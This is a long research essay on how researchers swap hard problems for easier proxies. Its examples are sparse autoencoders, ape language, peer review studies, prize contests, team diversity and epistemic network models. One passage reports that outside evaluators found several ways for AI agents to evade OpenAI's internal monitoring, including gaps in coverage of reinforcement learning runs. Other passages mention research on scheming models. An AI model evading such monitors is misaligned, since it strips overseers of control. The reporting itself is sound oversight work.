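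The DeepMind team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders because several attempts to use them had failed and the few successes seemed contrived. The team still thought the method could help researchers explore puzzling behaviour, but advised others to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

As with Terrace, people who had put years of work into an approach found the problem themselves, using a measure that did not depend on the approach being right. But Casper had asked for such comparisons first, and it is unclear whether this criticism influenced the team.

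In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's new plan to choose tasks that connect to specific safety goals and can be tested on today's models. This should make it harder to mistake progress on the method for progress on safety, but the tasks are still proxies. A tool that detects harmful requests from users may not help detect a model's own harmful aims, so the team will have to keep asking how far its results carry over to the safety goals.

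More direct evidence about the old proxy came in February 2026, when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created artificial data from 3,200 known directions, so they could count how many an autoencoder found. In their more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but one found 43% of the directions and the other three found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

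They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. If the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had found real concepts, these autoencoders should have done much worse than fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How interpretable the directions seem | 0.90 | 0.87 |
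| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to a model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" directions could still learn more than the phrase suggests. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so up to 36% (1 − 0.8²) of its squared length could come from training. The results therefore don't prove that fully trained autoencoders find nothing real. But researchers had been citing high scores on these measures as evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's concepts, and the results show that this evidence is weak.

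### Is the whole field looking under the streetlight?

John Wentworth (2024) makes a much broader accusation in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He claims that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of those on which humanity's survival may depend. He compares them to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

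Selection is part of the explanation. Suppose one newcomer takes on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves the field. Another works on something easier, has results after a few months, and continues with a funder's support. If 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough results to continue, then after two years two people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. Almost everyone left in the field is working on easy problems, although nobody has switched. If this is right, looking for the moment when a team went wrong will miss much of what happens.

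Wentworth also thinks that individuals flinch from hard problems and then find excuses. In some of the excuses Wentworth lists, researchers openly say that they are solving only a simpler version or hope to make limited progress. Those would not count as problem swaps, because the researchers know what has changed. The excuse Wentworth considers most common would count. In that case, the researcher never thinks about whether the easier problem helps with the harder one, and friends and colleagues act as if it does.

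The researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in most fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people make progress anyway. Gao compared Wentworth to the experts who once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, and who were right about many of the networks' faults but wrong to conclude that the research was leading nowhere. Wentworth answered that in alignment even the most popular work is poor. Gao countered that some of the most important papers on language models had attracted little interest at first, so popularity is a bad guide to whether a field is advancing.

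Later reviews of the essay were mixed. One reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another objected to "armchair psychologizing" about opponents. A third found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers can also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at one big problem. Even an organiser of ILIAD, a conference the essay singles out for praise, considered its dismissal of other work unfair and uninformed.

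The claim is also difficult to test. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is misdirected, apologises for doing so, and refers readers to other essays for arguments about particular research. Someone who believes the claim can dismiss any reason a researcher gives for working on an easier problem as another excuse. Terrace, by contrast, gave the people who disagreed with him counts they could check.

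In one commenter's experience, researchers were often willing to discuss how their work might fail, and even to change direction, when a critic had read it and explained the problem in its own terms. Critics who only repeated that the researchers were ignoring the hard part of alignment did not persuade them. Wentworth doubted that even detailed criticism would help, at least for research on controlling untrusted AI systems, because the people this research attracts would have to learn to think quite differently.

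### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Terrace and the DeepMind team caught their own swaps, but that doesn't show that insiders catch most of them. A list of known cases omits swaps that nobody noticed, and may also omit those that somebody noticed if nobody listened. In the discussion of Ngo's history, a researcher argued that people who leave a famous AI company get much more attention for their warnings than people who refused to join one. Ngo partly agreed, saying that the writer Ben Hoffman had made similar criticisms years earlier without the wider community taking much notice.

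Suppose there are 100 swaps, and insiders notice ten and outsiders notice another ten. If half of the insiders' discoveries become widely known but only a tenth of the outsiders' do, people will hear of five swaps found by insiders and one found by an outsider. Insiders will seem five times as good at noticing swaps, even though both groups noticed the same number. The other 94 swaps, including 80 that nobody noticed, will be missing from the record.

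Hindsight distorts the record in the other direction, by making reasonable decisions look like swaps. If ten teams each start with a simpler problem that has a 30% chance of leading to the one they care about, on average seven will solve only the simpler problem. A historian may accuse those seven of forgetting their goal and praise the other three for their patience, although all ten made the same choice. What the teams wrote at the time is a better guide than the outcome, particularly if they said what they would do next and what would make them stop.

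The evidence that a swap took place is strongest for ape language and sparse autoencoders, and much more contested in the other two cases.

| Case | What researchers meant to study | What critics say they studied instead | Who noticed | What made it visible | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape language | Whether apes can learn a language | Whether apes make signs that people can interpret | Terrace, an insider | Complete recordings, counts and a rival explanation | 10 years from the Gardners' first major paper |
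| AI scheming | Whether models covertly pursue goals of their own | Whether models misbehave when a prompt pushes them to | Summerfield and colleagues, outsiders to the framing but close to the field | A comparison with ape research and a check for missing controls | About 2 years |
| Human feedback | How to supervise AI on work that people cannot judge alone | How to make models give answers that people prefer | Habryka and Ngo, insiders; Hao and Mallaby, outsiders | Arguments about what was holding back sales, then ChatGPT's success | About 4 years to Habryka's objection, 9 to Ngo's history |
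| Sparse autoencoders | Which concepts a model uses | How to reconstruct a model's activity from a few directions | Casper, a critic of the approach; then the DeepMind team, insiders | Practical tasks and comparison with simpler methods | Under 2 years |

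## Does review by outsiders help?

Terrace was an insider who found the mistake himself, but few teams can count on an insider to do that. A team can instead ask an outsider, meaning someone who doesn't share its framing, regardless of employer. Nobody seems to have measured how often outsiders notice problem swaps. Researchers have measured how reviewers' verdicts change with their distance from the authors or the topic, but the main studies appear to contradict each other.

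### Close to the authors, close to the topic

Teplitskiy and colleagues studied the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. They measured the distance between reviewers and authors in steps through the co-authorship network. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors was one step away, a co-author's co-author was two steps away, and everyone else was at least three. When two people reviewed the same manuscript, the closer one scored it about 0.11 points higher for each step of difference between them, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). The predicted chance of recommending rejection was 7.1% for co-authors and 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

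Friendship could explain part of this. The journal let authors suggest reviewers, and authors had suggested more than half of the former co-authors who reviewed their work. But co-authors' co-authors also scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers, although they had little to gain from being kind. This supports the study's explanation that shared scientific views also raise scores. The researchers had no separate measure of manuscript quality, so they couldn't tell whether the close reviewers were too lenient or the distant ones too harsh.

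By contrast, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that the reviewers closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower, on a scale from 1 to 10, than the most distant reviewers did. They worked with a medical school that invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals, which the organisers assigned at random with the authors' names hidden. To measure closeness, the study compared the standard medical keywords for each proposal with those for the reviewer's own papers.

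Random assignment makes it unlikely that the closest experts received worse proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's flaws, whereas its merits are easier for anyone to see. They found no sign that reviewers were marking down rivals. The choice of reviewers also had a large effect on the rankings. Using only the closest experts' scores moved the average proposal by about 32 places.

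The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that outsiders are more open to new ideas. The researchers measured each proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised the scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals did markedly worse. The researchers found no significant difference between how experts and people further from the topic responded to novelty. They couldn't assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may really have been less promising. Still, people from other specialties may not like an unusual way of stating a problem any better than experts do.

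### Biased and better informed

Li studied committees that review grant applications at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). A 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes data on almost 100,000 applications. Li treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good applicants tend to have more citations, so a simple comparison could not have separated favour from merit. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, the published paper found that each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 2.2%.

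The related reviewers were also better judges. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (American Economic Association, 2017) reports that committees with such reviewers distinguished more sharply between projects that later earned many citations and those that didn't. Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

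A biased reviewer can still be the better choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 applications deserve funding. A reviewer from another specialty approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, or 30 good and 20 bad. A reviewer from a related specialty approves 92% of the good ones and, partly because they favour the area, 48% of the bad ones, or 46 good and 24 bad. The related reviewer approves more bad applications, but 66% of their approvals are good, compared with 60% for the other reviewer.

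Li, however, measures a project's quality by whether other scientists later cite its research. Those scientists often work in the same area, so they may share its framing. If the detector team's paper became popular among people who build similar detectors, its citations would suggest the reviewers had been right to approve it. Li's results are good evidence that related reviewers can predict what their field will value, but they don't show whether those reviewers would notice if their field were answering the wrong question.

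### Why the three studies differ

Each study measured a different kind of closeness.

| Study | What made a reviewer close | Could reviewers see the authors' names? | How close reviewers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Links through co-authorship | Yes | Gave higher scores |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Overlap in subject keywords | No | Gave lower scores |
| Li | Having cited the applicant | Yes | Favoured the applicant, but judged quality better |

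Visible applicant names may explain some of the disagreement. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, also found that applicants connected to a panel member were more likely to win grants from China's main science foundation. But hiding names is unlikely to remove all such favouritism, since Teplitskiy and colleagues review experiments on hiding them that found small and inconsistent effects. The tasks also differed, as NIH committees discuss applications together, while the medical school's reviewers worked alone on proposals of about six pages.

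The results are easier to reconcile if reviewers are stricter when they know the subject and more lenient when they share the authors' approach. Suppose one possible reviewer of the detector team's paper builds probes from instructed lies, and another has argued for years that instructed lies aren't deception. Both would be very close to the paper when measured by subject keywords, but perhaps only the first would be close when measured by co-authorship, and that reviewer would probably be more lenient.

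The second reviewer looks like the best choice for catching a swap, because this person knows enough to understand the data and has no reason to accept the label. None of the three studies tested this combination, so the recommendation is an inference. "Independent review" can also describe very different things. A reviewer from a distant subject may know too little to object, and one who has never met the authors may have learned the subject from the same papers they did.

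For review to help, an outsider's objection must also affect the decision. Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, found that when reviewers' differing viewpoints make editors less certain about a paper, editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer. One sceptic among several approving reviewers may therefore have more influence at a journal than a lone dissenter has in a meeting. The same tendency would let a reviewer with a mistaken objection block good work.

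### Outsiders with new answers

The best-known evidence that outsiders help comes from contests. In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to determine longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, insisted that only an astronomical method could work. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a better clock.

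*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) uses this story to introduce a modern version. The study covered 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve and then posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. Outsiders solved 49 of them. In one of these cases, staff at a company's laboratory didn't understand the toxicological significance of a pathology they had observed, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the company. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field.

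Jeppesen and Lakhani also surveyed people who had submitted solutions, asking how far each problem lay from their own expertise on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This is weak evidence, because only 39 of the 320 people in the analysis were winners and the effect was barely significant. People also chose which problems to attempt, and a crystallographer with nothing to offer on a toxicology problem would probably not have entered. The result therefore doesn't mean a company could do as well by picking a distant expert at random.

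These contests also need a clearly stated problem and criteria for recognising a solution, which Jeppesen and Lakhani call preconditions. Parliament specified how accurate a method had to be, so Harrison's clock could win even though Newton had expected a different solution. Of the InnoCentive winners, 72.5% based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed, so the contests worked largely by finding somebody who already knew a method that fitted the problem.

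Outsiders can supply a new answer without noticing that the question has changed. If the detector team posted its spreadsheet online with a prize for beating 96%, a physicist might reach 99%. The physicist would be new to the field but would have accepted its framing by entering, since the prize goes to whoever best predicts the column headed "deceptive". Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that people from other fields could also help define problems, and that a contest nobody wins may mean the company has misconceived the problem. Their data can't test either idea. Even if the second is right, it wouldn't help the detector team, because someone would win its contest.

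### Outsiders who stay away

People who see a field differently may also decide not to enter it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists after their premature deaths. The scientists' collaborators published far less in those areas. Scientists who had not collaborated with them published 8% more articles there on average, and these additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of their authors were new to the field.

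Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive. Even if the leader turns no one away, newcomers may expect referees and funders who admire the leader's work to dislike theirs. Some of these barriers remain after the leader's death, since newcomers mostly entered fields that were less hostile to outside ideas.

Alignment research has influential leaders and few funders, so it may lose potential critics in the same way. But the life scientists were established figures in mature fields, whereas alignment research is growing so quickly that many newcomers have entered without the death of a leader. An increase in articles by newcomers is only indirect evidence about framing, because newcomers can either answer the old question better or ask a different one.

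### Prizes for ideas and for criticism

Alignment researchers have tried contests of their own. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, an AI might guard a diamond that people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while the people see nothing wrong. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows rather than what the people watching would believe.

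ARC judged each proposal by trying to think of a situation in which it would fail. According to its published results, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including smaller awards, it paid out $274,000. No entry solved the problem. ARC grouped many of the ideas into a few families and described counterexamples to them.

The contest seems to have been a good way to collect ideas, and the counterexamples made ARC's reasoning easy to dispute. But the entrants may not have been outsiders, because ARC advertised on forums that alignment researchers already read. ARC also set the question and the test, so someone who thought latent knowledge was the wrong thing to look for would have had little reason to spend a month on a proposal.

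A contest for criticism can invite that kind of challenge. Effective altruists held one in 2022 that drew 341 entries and paid $120,000 in prizes. One of the top prizes went to a detailed critique of the model that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to estimate how much good a donation does. The critique was useful, but the critic largely accepted GiveWell's question and showed how to answer it more carefully. People involved in the movement did most of the judging. Even if they were fair, they may have found it easier to recognise errors in a model than problems with its purpose.

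Prizes do give people a reason to voice doubts that might otherwise lose them goodwill. A $5,000 prize might outweigh the awkwardness of criticising three colleagues for the detector team's newest member. The contest would then have revealed something an insider already knew, which is valuable but doesn't require an outsider.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks working out why, a more demanding exercise than judging criticisms for a prize. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven participants were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

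The worried group and the sceptics read background material, debated online and met on video calls. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end.

The project did little to bring the two sides together, but it was more successful at finding out what they disagreed about. When the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon things might go wrong and what counted as a catastrophe. Someone who saw only the estimates for 2100 might have assumed that the sceptics expected AI to turn out well.

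This is closer to what a team with a problem swap needs. A critic could help the detector team by showing that the two sides mean different things by "deception", even if nobody changed their estimate of how good the probe is. But the organisers chose the forecasters because they obviously disagreed, whereas the detector team would first have to find someone who disagreed with it.

### Paying people from other fields

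Some funders are trying to increase the number of such people. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and invited proposals from fields such as economics, cognitive science and computational complexity theory. PIBBSS, a fellowship that began in 2022, brings in researchers who study complex or intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems.

These programmes could solve part of the problem Azoulay and colleagues describe, because a grant makes it less risky to enter an unfamiliar field. A newcomer may also know methods that insiders don't. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, have expressed frustration that new recruits to mechanistic interpretability tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage much with mainstream academic venues.

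How much the newcomers keep their own framings depends on what the funder asks them to do. The Alignment Project publishes a research agenda, which helps economists see where their field might be useful but also defines the problems for them. Mentors do something similar in conversation. A funder could reserve part of its budget for applicants who want to dispute the agenda, though it would need reviewers who could tell a good challenge from a misunderstanding.

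### Independent of the company, close to its framing

AI companies have recently given outside evaluators much more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

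METR has contradicted both companies' assurances or exposed gaps in their safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI is speeding up its research. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and said the report understated this acceleration. In a separate assessment in November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

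Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had at least put a different estimate on record, though Anthropic's statement doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind.

Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that, when they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models. People who hear that a company monitors its agents may assume that this includes agents in training, and the researchers needed access to discover that it did not.

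METR is independent of these companies but may share their way of thinking. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR hired people from funding and career organisations associated with effective altruism. METR began as a project of ARC, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. Anthropic and METR probably agree on much of what a risk report should measure, which would make it easier for METR to notice when a measurement is wrong.

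Shared framing is an advantage for that kind of check. An evaluator who had never thought about AI speeding up AI research would have needed months to learn what METR's staff already knew. But if everyone involved has misunderstood what makes acceleration dangerous, METR could correct the estimate and leave the misunderstanding in place. By the earlier calculation of correlated errors, adding a fifth or tenth evaluator with the same background would hardly reduce that risk. Companies could continue to have METR check their answers and also ask someone with a different background whether the questions make sense.

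Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about the acceleration, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but it leaves readers who doubt METR's framing with only the choice to trust METR or ignore it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure so that safety claims can be checked without releasing dangerous or commercially sensitive details to everyone. Under this system, an evaluator from another discipline could be given the evidence on the same conditions as METR.

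### What outsiders get wrong

Outsiders often lack the information they need even when nothing is secret. Navaie's pilot examined ten alignment papers, and only one met its standard for transparency. If the detector team published its 96% result but not its prompts, an outsider could not discover that every lie followed an instruction, though the team's newest member could by scrolling down a spreadsheet.

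Adding reviewers doesn't make up for knowledge that all of them lack. Boudreau and colleagues warn that averaging the opinions of many less knowledgeable people may not replace an expert, because none of them can notice what the expert would. A hundred people who have never trained a probe could all miss that test questions had leaked into the training data. The detector team therefore still needs reviewers who build probes, even though those reviewers are poorly placed to question the label.

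Newcomers also raise objections that people in the field answered years ago. Replying takes time, but the bigger problem is that a team that keeps hearing the same mistakes may stop listening. Suppose an outsider raises ten objections in random order, and only one is both new and right. If the researchers lose patience after five, there is a 50% chance that they never hear it. Insiders can be too quick to assume that an objection is old. "We dealt with that" is a good reply only if somebody can point to an earlier answer that doesn't depend on the framing in dispute.

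Outsiders also have their own framings. Navaie observes that mainstream AI research usually rewards good average performance, whereas safety research has to account for rare and severe failures. A reviewer from mainstream machine learning might consider 96% an excellent result and suggest a larger dataset, but for safety it could matter more whether the remaining 4% included the lies a scheming model would tell.

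Some outsiders will also dismiss the whole project. David Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some of the forum's unsupported claims had led established academics to think its users were overconfident beginners. An academic who thinks this may reject a sound paper because it uses the forum's vocabulary. The detector team would learn little from such a review, even if the reviewer's framing was very different from its own.

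The team could reduce these problems by controlling what an outsider sees first. It could give someone the prompts, answers and scores, without the title or column heading, and ask what question the experiment answers. If the outsider replies "whether a probe can tell when a model has been told to lie", the team can compare that with its proposal. It could then supply the background, which would help the outsider judge the work but could no longer shape that first description. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure, but it needs only one reader and an hour or two, and the reader doesn't have to know what is wrong with the paper.

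## Do more varied teams and communities do better?

The detector team could recruit people who see the problem differently and work with them from the start, instead of showing one outsider a draft. Advice to build more varied teams is common, but "varied" can mean several things. Members can differ in demographic characteristics such as age, sex, nationality and ethnicity. They can differ in their training and jobs, as when a chemist works with an accountant. They can also differ in how they understand the problem, and only this kind of difference directly affects a shared framing. Researchers measure it least often, because personnel files list people's ages and degrees but not what they think "deception" means.

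Varied backgrounds can still help indirectly if people with different backgrounds tend to have different framings. Suppose 10% of machine-learning researchers would question whether instructed lies count as deception, compared with 40% of philosophers. Four machine-learning researchers chosen at random have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of including at least one who would question this. Replacing one of them with a philosopher raises the chance to 56% (1 − 0.9³ × 0.6). But the replacement makes no difference if only 10% of philosophers would question it, and nobody seems to have measured the actual percentages.

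### Small average effects

Several meta-analyses have examined whether more varied teams perform better. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) combined 35 studies of the quality and quantity of teams' work. *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (Joshi and Roh, 2009) covered 8,757 teams in real organisations. Van Dijk and colleagues (2012) combined 146 studies, and Triana and colleagues (2021) combined 94 studies of differences in personality, values and culture.

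The largest analysis is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* by Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), who searched in 13 languages and found 2,638 results in 615 reports. Nearly half of the results were about management teams, mostly at the top of companies.

| Meta-analysis | Demographic variety | Variety of job or task background | Cognitive or "deep" variety |
|---|---|---|---|
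| Horwitz and Horwitz | Not significant | 0.10 | – |
| Joshi and Roh | −0.03 | 0.04 | – |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.05 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Triana and colleagues | – | – | −0.01 (no link) |
| Wallrich and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The numbers are correlations with performance. The categories differ somewhat between studies. For example, Joshi and Roh count education as task background, while Wallrich and colleagues count it as cognitive.

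Wallrich and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.024 between team variety and performance. If both follow a bell curve, the more varied of two teams will perform better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. With r = 0.024, this is 50.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The average effect is near zero, but Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so variety seems to help some teams and harm others. It is harder to say which teams benefit. Joshi and Roh found that the effects doubled or tripled once they took industry, occupation and type of team into account, but the effects were very small to begin with. Wallrich and colleagues hoped to test whether variety helps more when members feel safe speaking up, but too few studies had reported how safe members felt.

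The "cognitive" results are less relevant to a shared framing than they might seem, because 32% of them concerned level of education and 28% concerned the subject of members' degrees. By these measures, a team with a physicist and a computer scientist is varied even if both learned what "deception" means from the same supervisor. The results for personality and intelligence were inconclusive, and differences in values had no significant link with performance.

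Deeper differences can also make it harder to work together. Triana and colleagues found more conflict in teams whose members differed in personality, values or culture (a correlation of 0.14). *Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity*, a 2024 article, reports two laboratory experiments in which representational gaps hurt communication and performance.

### Research teams

Variety seems to help research teams slightly more than others. Wallrich and colleagues found a correlation of 0.058 for teams in research and development, compared with 0.020 for other teams. The correlation was 0.056 for outcomes involving creativity or innovation, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes. Cognitive and job-related variety, though not demographic variety, also had a stronger link with performance on more complex tasks. This fits the idea that people with different knowledge are most useful when the work is difficult.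 But even with a correlation of 0.058, the more varied of two research teams would do better only 51.8% of the time.

An older study by Ancona and Caldwell suggests why the gain might be so small. They studied 45 new-product teams at five high-technology companies. Teams whose members had more varied jobs communicated more with people outside the team, and managers rated teams with more outside communication as more innovative. Teams whose members had joined the company at different times were better at clarifying their goals. Yet the overall effect of variety on performance was negative. Ancona and Caldwell think varied teams may have had more creative ideas but more trouble working together to carry them out.

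Both benefits could help the detector team. Someone from another department might talk to people who use the word "deception" differently, and clarifying goals might lead the team back to its proposal. But the study measured ratings of innovation and performance, not whether anyone noticed that the goal had changed.

Citations and novelty, two common measures of scientific work, can both be high even when a paper's framing is wrong. Citations may come from people who share that framing, as with the grants Li studied. A paper that combined interpretability with the psychology of lying might count as novel because few papers use both sets of keywords, yet still treat instructed lies as strategic deception. A team that noticed this mistake and spent six months collecting better examples might publish one fewer paper and so look less productive.

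### The claim that diversity beats ability

The best-known theoretical argument for varied teams is in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They imagine a set of possible solutions, each with a fixed value, and several problem-solvers who try to find the best one. A solver starts from some solution, improves it as far as they can, and hands the result to the next solver. The team stops when nobody can improve it further.

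A small invented example has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the value each of three solvers reaches alone.

| Starting value | Solver P | Solver Q | Solver R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

P does best alone, but two copies of P get stuck at 3. Q and R are both worse than P, yet together they always reach 4, because Q gets to 3 from below and R can improve on 3. A team can therefore do better with two weaker members who get stuck in different places than with two strong members who get stuck in the same place.

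Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that each solver fails from at least one starting point, and that every solution except the best can be improved by some solver. It also assumes that there is a single best solver and that extra copies of the same solver add nothing. If someone draws solvers at random from such a pool, with unlimited copies of each, then for some large enough numbers of solvers the randomly drawn team will outperform an equally large team of the best individuals.

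*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) argued that this is little more than a restatement of the assumptions. If you choose a team from six solvers by rolling a die 50 times, all six will almost certainly appear, so by assumption the team always finds the best solution. If you instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the 50 best solvers, the best of the six will turn up about 1,667 times. All 50 will then be copies of that one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails, so the random team does better. This differs from real hiring, where employers don't choose among thousands of copies of the same six applicants.

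Thompson also found a mathematical error. The proof fails if two solutions can have the same value, although an extra condition fixes this.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which doesn't depend on the theorem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it with 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver has three numbers between 1 and 12, such as 4, 7 and 11. It tries moving each number of places around the circle and stays only where the value is higher. Teams of nine random solvers reached an average of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best individuals tended to use the same few numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

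Thompson thought the random teams did well because they were random, and found that the most varied teams possible did worse than a typical random team. Grim and colleagues reply that some varied teams regularly beat random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also argues that variety explains the random teams' success. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's objections but considers the point about randomness valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson and changes the assumptions to get a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

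Grim and colleagues point out that when the values of solutions are completely random, being good at one problem doesn't predict being good at the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When they made neighbouring solutions similar in value, some solvers did well on many problems of the same kind, as real experts do, and teams of these experts typically beat more varied teams. The result also depended on how the team worked together and how many methods were available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

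Hong and Page's result, even if correct, addresses a different problem from the detector team's. In their model, all the solvers agree on what each solution is worth, and that value never changes. A swap changes how the team values solutions, so a more varied group might only find a better answer to the wrong question.

### When a community settles too soon

A whole community can also lose a good idea by agreeing too quickly. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) models researchers choosing between two methods. They all know that method A works 50% of the time. Method B works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers think it might work only 49.9% of the time.

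In each round, each researcher runs 1,000 trials of whichever method they think is better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. If B succeeds k times in 1,000 trials, a researcher multiplies the odds that B is better by (0.501/0.499)²ᵏ⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Suppose B has an unlucky round and succeeds only 485 times. About one batch in six is this bad or worse. The odds a researcher gives B shrink by a factor of 0.887, so a researcher who was 52% confident in B is now 49% confident and switches to A. If everyone switches, nobody collects more data on B and the community never discovers its mistake.

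Whether everyone switches depends partly on who sees the unlucky result. If ten researchers all share results with each other, all ten see it. If each shares only with two neighbours in a ring, three see it and the other seven may keep testing B. Zollman found that communities with fewer links were more likely to settle on the better method, but took longer.

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) recounts a real case that Zollman used to illustrate the danger of early consensus. In 1954 an influential but flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. They settled on acid as the cause of ulcers, and the bacterial explanation gained ground again only after work by Warren and Marshall in 1983. If fewer people had known of the 1954 study, someone might have tested the bacterial explanation sooner.

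However, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that fewer links help only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the methods. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully linked community was under two percentage points when the better method, B, worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when B worked 52.5% of the time. With 100 researchers and B again working 50.1% of the time, the fully linked community still found the better method in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

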